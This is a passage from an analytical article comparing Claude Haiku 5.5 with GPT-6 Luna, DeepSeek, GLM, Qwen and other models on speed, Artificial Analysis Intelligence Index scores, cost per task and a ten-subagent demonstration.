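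These two figures are consistent if the model accounts for only part of the delay. Running 2.5 times as fast cuts the model's time by 60%. If every turn improved that much and Haiku needed the same number of turns, a 30% overall saving would mean that the model had taken half of the original time, and tools and other software the rest. But 2.5 is the best case, so most turns probably improved by less. The 30% figure is more useful to someone waiting for the agent to finish.

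Box, a company that stores and manages business files, reported that Haiku 5.5 had about half the latency of Haiku 4.5. Both results come from customers that Anthropic chose to feature, so they are probably better than average, but they are still useful because each company tested the model on its own work. Neither result is evidence about Luna, because Box compared Haiku 5.5 with Haiku 4.5, and Riley doesn't name the model that Asana uses now.

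### What Willison's drawings show

Haiku 5.5 produced about 219 tokens a second at max effort (67,647 tokens in 5 minutes and 9 seconds) and roughly 267 at low effort (about 1,870 tokens in 7 seconds) when drawing Willison's pelicans. Its true output speeds are slightly higher because both times include the wait for the first token.

The low-effort figure is less precise because Willison gives the time to the nearest second, so the speed could be anywhere from about 250 to 290. Max effort may really have slowed Haiku down, perhaps because a model has more text to take into account as its output grows, or Anthropic's servers may have been busier. One drawing at each effort level isn't enough to tell which.

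The drawing took 44 times as long at max effort, mainly because Haiku wrote 36 times as many tokens. No plausible difference in output speed between two small models would make up for that, so a customer who finds Haiku too slow should try a lower effort setting before looking for a faster model.

Token rates also slightly overstate Haiku 5.5's speed advantage over Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 writes 219 tokens a second, 2.3 times the 95 that Artificial Analysis measured for Haiku 4.5 on Anthropic's service. But the new tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces, so Haiku 5.5's rate is equivalent to about 170 of the older model's tokens a second, or 1.8 times as fast. That is close to Box's result, although Box's also depends on how much each model reasoned.

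### Whether Haiku is faster than Luna

This evidence does not support press claims that Haiku 5.5 is faster than GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's ranking does not include Luna, and Willison timed only Haiku. *Claude Haiku 5.5 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the AI provider comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed no speeds for Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft or Google the day after the model's release. Claims published at launch therefore probably relied on Anthropic's wording or a reporter's own impression.

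Several measurements of the previous Luna, from the GPT-5.6 family, show how much speed figures vary, though they can't replace tests of the new one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists the older model at 160 tokens a second at xhigh effort, while the company's *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Grok 4.3* lists it at 118 at the same setting. The figures probably differ because the company measured at different times, and a provider's speed changes with its equipment and the number of customers using it.

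Vercel's figures vary just as widely between providers. The table shows Vercel's typical results for live traffic, and the last row covers Willison's max-effort drawing.

| Model | Time to first token | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.4–0.5 seconds | 90–110 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.6–2.4 seconds | 96–159 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fast version | 0.5 seconds | 294 |
| Haiku 5.5, one drawing | no figure | about 219 |

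Haiku 5.5 probably writes more tokens per second than the previous Luna did at standard speed. The only speed measurement for Haiku 5.5 is 37% above the highest one for the previous Luna at that setting. But the two companies divide text into tokens differently, so the gap in words per second could be larger or smaller.

The fast version of the old Luna, which Vercel lists at twice the standard price per token, also beat Haiku's 219 tokens a second. A claim that Haiku was faster than that model could therefore have been true of the standard version only, which is why the words "at standard speed" matter in Anthropic's claim too.

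GPT-6 Luna could be faster or slower than its predecessor, because the efficiency gains behind its lower price may not have sped up each answer. For example, a provider can save money by having each chip serve more customers at once, which tends to slow down each answer.

Even reliable output speeds for both models wouldn't show which one finishes first. If Haiku writes twice as fast as Luna but needs more than twice as many tokens, it finishes later. Artificial Analysis also measures the average time a model takes per task in its main set of tests, including reasoning. Comparing those times would be much more informative, provided the comparison gave each model's effort level. For a particular job, a customer can learn more by timing both models from start to finish on a few dozen real requests. The customer would also have to check the results, because redoing a bad answer would use up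 the time saved.

### Ten subagents and an egg rack

Several models working at once can finish a job sooner than one. Anthropic demonstrated this with a task involving an egg rack, which Opus 5.5 did first by itself and then with ten Haiku 5.5 subagents.

| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 alone | 3 minutes 37 seconds | $0.47 |
| Opus 5.5 with ten Haiku subagents | 58 seconds | $0.14 |

The team was 3.7 times as fast and cost 70% less. Ten subagents didn't make the job ten times as fast because some of the work has to happen in sequence. For example, Opus has to divide up the job before the subagents can start, and their results have to be combined at the end.

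If Haiku worked at the same speed as Opus and the ten subagents split their part evenly, about 81% of the original work must have run in parallel. The subagents would have finished that part in 18 seconds, and Opus would have taken 40 seconds to do the remaining 19%. Haiku is faster than Opus at standard speed, so the parallel share could have been somewhat smaller.

The cost, like the time, suggests that Opus handed most of the work to Haiku. If the team used as many tokens in total as Opus did alone, with the same mix of input and output, Haiku must have handled about 72% of them, at a fortieth of Opus's price.

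The time saving may owe little to Haiku itself, since ten Opus subagents working in parallel might have finished nearly as quickly. They would have cost far more, so Haiku's main contribution was probably to lower the cost. Like Cognition's Devin Fusion result, the demonstration has no run with Luna as the subagent, so it gives no reason to prefer Haiku to Luna.

One demonstration can show that an arrangement works, but not how often it works or how much it usually saves. Anthropic chose the task, and companies tend to choose examples that make their products look good. Another run of the same task could take more or less time, since Opus might divide the work differently.

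The time saved depends mostly on whether a job splits into independent parts. Ten subagents could summarize 200 documents by taking 20 each. Finding a fault in a program often can't be split this way, because each test depends on the result of the one before. Ten subagents might not speed that up, and could slow it down, since Opus would have to write their instructions and check their results.

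## Independent tests and the Chinese low-cost models

Haiku 5.5 scores 36 out of 100 at max effort on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from nine tests. It outscores every model on the index that customers can download and run themselves, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Meta's newer Muse Ember also scores 36 but costs a third as much per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

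Artificial Analysis's announcement of the current index doesn't include a score for Luna, so it doesn't show whether Haiku or Luna is better value. Other results for the two models suggest that Haiku is more capable at max effort and that Luna is cheaper on long jobs.

### What the index measures

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026. The table combines information from the announcement with task counts from the company's methodology.

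| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Weight | Change in version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects | 91 | 15% | None |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 132 | 15% | New |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a command line | 70 | 15% | New |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | Revised |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long jobs in a command line | 66 | 10% | None |
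| HLE-Diamond | Exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | Revised |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 40 | 10% | Revised |
| AutomationBench-AA | Chores across several office apps | 657 | 5% | None |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | None |

Some of these tests are strict. In AutomationBench-AA, the model works in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task sets goals for the model and lists things it must not change, called guardrails. A model that breaks even one guardrail gets no credit for the task. Each GDP.pdf task includes about 46 pages of documents, and an answer passes only if it meets every one of about 13 criteria.

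AA-Omniscience gives two-thirds of its weight to correct answers and one-third to not guessing. A model that replied "I don't know" to all 3,000 questions would earn 5 points toward its overall index score.

Coding and science make up half of the index. A company that uses Haiku to sort customer requests needs neither, so the index is a better guide to a small model's performance on difficult work than on routine jobs. It has a big advantage over Anthropic's launch table because one outside company tests all the models under the same conditions. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight, which limits leaks into training data.

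### From token prices to cost per task

Artificial Analysis also calculates the average cost of a task in the index. For each test, it adds up the cost of new input, cached text, reasoning and answers, then divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the results using the index weights, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. For example, if office tasks in AA-Briefcase cost $2 each, they add 30 cents to the average, while exam questions in HLE-Diamond that cost 2 cents each add only a fifth of a cent.

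When Artificial Analysis introduced this measure in June, it divided the total bill by the total number of tasks. With the tests in version 5, that method would give the 3,000 factual questions 58% of the weight and the 91 office tasks less than 2%. The weighted average gives each group 15%. It therefore counts long jobs, where Haiku's higher prices apply, much more heavily than the June method would.

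Artificial Analysis calculates cost from the token counts that each provider reports, so differences between tokenizers also affect the cost. For cached text, it uses live measurements of how often the provider recognizes text it has already processed.

### Why scores from different versions don't mix

Haiku 4.5's score has fallen sharply as the index has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists a score of 30 on version 4.1.1, and its *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists 17 on version 4.3.2. On version 5, Haiku 4.5 scores 7, only slightly more than a model could earn by admitting ignorance on every factual question. Haiku 5.5 scores 36 on that version, so Anthropic's small model has gained 29 points in a year, not the 6 points suggested by a comparison with the old score of 30.

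Version 5 is harder partly because Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode (a programming test) and AA-LCR (a test of reasoning over long texts). It also revised three of the tests it kept. For CritPt, it started with 70 physics questions and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. New or revised tests now make up 65% of the weight.

On 8 October, while version 4.3 was in use, 量子位 reported that Haiku 5.5 had overtaken DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on test scores. Haiku was still ahead of DeepSeek on version 5, even though DeepSeek had updated its model in the meantime. The version 5 announcement doesn't include Luna, so its position relative to the others is less clear.

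Effort settings also matter more in version 5. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at max effort and 35 at low, and the gap between Sonnet's low and max scores grew from 20 points to 29 with Sonnet 5.5. Artificial Analysis's announcement gives Haiku's score only at max effort, where it gets 36. At low effort, Haiku would score 13 if it lost as many points as Opus, or about 22 if it lost the same proportion. At medium, its default, Haiku therefore probably scores well below 36, and perhaps below DeepSeek's score at max.

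### Where Luna would probably rank

Anthropic's launch table includes the same versions of two of the index's nine tests, so readers can estimate how much those two contribute to the gap between Haiku and Luna.

The index converts an AA-Briefcase score to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Haiku's 1578 becomes 54% and Luna's 1336 becomes 42%, a difference worth 1.8 points on the index. Haiku's published lead on Terminal-Bench is worth another 2.3 points, or about 1.5 if Haiku would score between 30% and 34% on the public leaderboard.

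Haiku's lead on these two tests is therefore worth 3 to 4 points on the index. If the two models were level on the other seven tests, Luna would score 32 or 33, about the same as DeepSeek. A lower score seems more likely than a higher one, since Haiku led on all six tests in Anthropic's table that had scores for both models. But the other seven tests make up three-quarters of the index, so this estimate is rough.

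Luna may also be weaker than the model it replaced. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), published the day after the release, says that Luna "went backwards" in the only independent measurement available. Artificial Analysis reports that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 37 at max effort on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, more than twice Haiku 4.5's score on the same version. If Digital Matters was referring to that index, the new Luna scored below 37 on version 4.3. It would then be slightly less capable than its predecessor, at about half the price.

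### Which of the two gives more for the money

Luna has an advantage on cost because the index includes long jobs. For its summary prices, Artificial Analysis assumes a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output tokens. At short-prompt prices, a million tokens in that mix cost 7.7 cents on either model. Haiku's price rises to 38.5 cents once prompts pass 100,000 tokens, while Luna's stays the same up to 272,000.

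Many of Haiku's prompts in the index probably pass 100,000 tokens, since AA-Briefcase alone allows up to 500 turns per task. If half of Haiku's tokens were in prompts that long and Luna's prompts stayed below its own threshold, Haiku would cost three times as much as Luna for the same number of tokens.

Haiku probably doesn't save that many tokens. On 17 November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was the only model from outside OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's frontier of scores and output tokens. This means that for any Haiku setting on the chart, some other model scored at least as high without using more tokens. That model may have been one of OpenAI's larger ones, so the chart doesn't prove that Luna uses fewer tokens than Haiku.

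Luna therefore looks like the better value for long agent jobs, unless they are so difficult that Luna often fails. It is less clear which model is the better value for short prompts. On the day of Haiku's release, Willison concluded that Haiku had the same price as Luna and higher reported scores up to 100,000 tokens, and that Luna looked like "a much better deal" above that. His comparison holds for token prices, but extra reasoning could still make Haiku cost more on short prompts.

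Readers could answer the question directly if the index gave scores and costs for both models at several effort levels. Scores from other outside testers, such as Epoch AI, Arena, ARC Prize or Vals AI, would also help if they covered both models at known settings.

### DeepSeek and GLM

DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October, and Artificial Analysis calls the new release V4.1 Flash 1017. At max effort, it scores 32 on version 5, which is 4 points behind Haiku. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z AI, also scores 32 at max effort.

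Haiku's lead over DeepSeek is probably real but not large. Several of the tests have fewer than 150 tasks, and a different selection of tasks could move the gap by perhaps 2 points either way (one standard error). About a quarter of the lead comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, where Haiku scored 20% and DeepSeek 13%, so customers who don't need a model for scientific research should expect a smaller difference. On GDPval-AA, which tests ordinary office work and is no longer part of the index, Haiku was only 20 Elo points ahead of the earlier V4.1 Flash.

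量子位 compared Haiku with GLM-5.3-Flash, a separate, cheaper version of GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis's announcement gives no score for the Flash version. If its weights were available and Artificial Analysis had tested it by then, it scored at most 32, the highest score of any model with released weights.

量子位 found that Haiku 5.5 is cheaper than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even at DeepSeek's lower off-peak rates, for everything except cached input, as long as the prompt stays within 100,000 tokens. This implies that DeepSeek's off-peak prices were above $0.10 per million uncached input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Haiku's price advantage is larger at peak times.

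DeepSeek's cheaper cached input matters little for short prompts. In Artificial Analysis's standard mix, cached text makes up 70% of the tokens but only 9% of the bill at Haiku's short-prompt prices, so even free cached input would save little. It matters more for an agent that keeps rereading a long history. Above 100,000 tokens, Haiku's cached input costs at least five times as much as DeepSeek's off-peak rate, unless DeepSeek also charges more for long prompts. DeepSeek is therefore probably cheaper for long jobs that can run at off-peak times.

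DeepSeek would have compared better on price a few months earlier. In August, Willison (2026) listed its previous model, V4 Flash, at $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, and thought it might be the best value available. If 量子位's comparison is right, V4.1 Flash costs at least 85% more for output, even at off-peak times.

Customers can download DeepSeek's weights, which gives them options that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers with these models. A company can run DeepSeek on its own machines, keep its data there, and continue using the same version after DeepSeek replaces it. It can also choose among hosting companies. Speed and price therefore depend on the host as well as the model, so there is no single DeepSeek speed to compare with Haiku's.

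Running such a model in-house isn't easy, however. The July release of V4 Flash had 304 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and took up 167 gigabytes. That is more than an ordinary desktop graphics card can hold, so a company would need specialized equipment. At Haiku's prices, it would have to process a great deal of text before the equipment saved money, so privacy and control are better reasons to run the model in-house.

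### Qwen and Gemini Flash

Some of Alibaba's Qwen models are small enough to run on a desktop computer. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters and would take up about 15 gigabytes if stored in the same compact form as V4 Flash, so it would fit on a single high-end graphics card. Willison called the model "truly astonishing" after comparing it with models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

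It is still unlikely to match Haiku 5.5 on the index. As with GLM-5.3-Flash, its version 5 score can't be above 32 if Artificial Analysis had tested it by the announcement.

Older Qwen models can be compared directly with Haiku 4.5. On version 4.1.1 of the index, Qwen3.5 35B A3B tied with Haiku 4.5 at 30 points. Qwen cost $0.24 per task at its cheapest setting and Haiku cost $0.22, so customers who paid someone else to run the free Qwen model saved no money. On version 4.3.2, the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B scored 14 to Haiku 4.5's 17, so before Haiku 5.5 came out, customers could run a model at home that was nearly as good as Anthropic's cheapest.

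Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, its fourth Flash model in less than four months. Artificial Analysis's 17 November chart of index score against cost per task gives some indirect evidence about its value. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on the frontier, so for each Google or Chinese model on the chart, another company's model scored at least as high at the same or lower cost. Haiku may not have been on the frontier either, so the chart doesn't show that it was better value than Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek.

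### Two early verdicts on Haiku's value

量子位 judged that Haiku 5.5's average cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests fell outside the ideal range, despite the model's low token prices. It was probably referring to Artificial Analysis's chart of index scores against cost, which marks a "most attractive quadrant" for models that score high and cost little. The quadrant's edges are partly a presentation choice, so a model just outside it may be nearly as good a buy as one just inside.

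Later results support 量子位's main point. Muse Ember equals Haiku's score at a third of the cost, which shows that Haiku at max effort is expensive for what it achieves. However, 量子位 was writing about version 4.3, and the Muse Ember comparison almost certainly uses version 5, so the two findings don't measure exactly the same thing.

The French technology news site LeMagIT argues in *Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) that Haiku 5.5 improves notably on Haiku 4.5 but struggles to match the value of GPT-6 Luna and the Chinese models.

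The claim about Luna is plausible for long jobs, because Haiku's prices are higher above 100,000 tokens. In July, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) also described the earlier GPT-5.6 Luna as particularly cost-efficient, even before OpenAI cut its price by about 80%. For short prompts, LeMagIT's verdict would be right only if Luna made up for its lower scores by using far fewer tokens.

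The evidence for the claim about Chinese models is weaker. DeepSeek had a large lead on value in June, when its larger V4 Pro scored 44 on version 4.1 at 4 cents per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 55 at 99 cents. By October, Haiku had lower token prices than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash for most short-prompt work and scored slightly higher. DeepSeek could still be better value if it finishes tasks with fewer tokens or if most of the work involves long prompts. LeMagIT's verdict was reasonable for those jobs but too broad for small models in general.

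### Cheaper ways to score 36

Haiku at max effort also competes with larger models at lower effort. Artificial Analysis gives these version 5 scores and costs for several alternatives.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 36 | three times Muse Ember's |
| Muse Ember | 36 | a third of Haiku 5.5's |
| Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
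| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, max | 32 | no figure |
| GLM-5.3, max | 32 | no figure |
| Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 7 | $0.53 |

Haiku 4.5's cost gives only a rough estimate of Haiku 5.5's. At max effort, Haiku 5.5 cost 0.42 times as much per task as Haiku 4.5 on OSWorld and 3.6 times as much on GDPval-AA. Applying those ratios to Haiku 4.5's 53 cents gives a range of 22 cents to $1.92. At the upper end, Haiku 5.5 would cost more than Opus 5.5 at low effort, which scores almost the same. It would also cost more than GPT-6.1 Terra at max effort, which costs 96 cents and is among the ten highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's chart.

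OpenAI's mid-priced Sol may be an even stronger rival. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores span 20 points, so its lowest setting should score about 35. If its cost falls tenfold from max to low effort, as Opus's does, it would cost about 13 cents per task, less than the lowest estimate for Haiku. The real reduction could be much smaller, but Sol at low effort is still worth testing for customers considering Haiku at max, even though Sol's tokens cost 20 times as much as Haiku's for short prompts.
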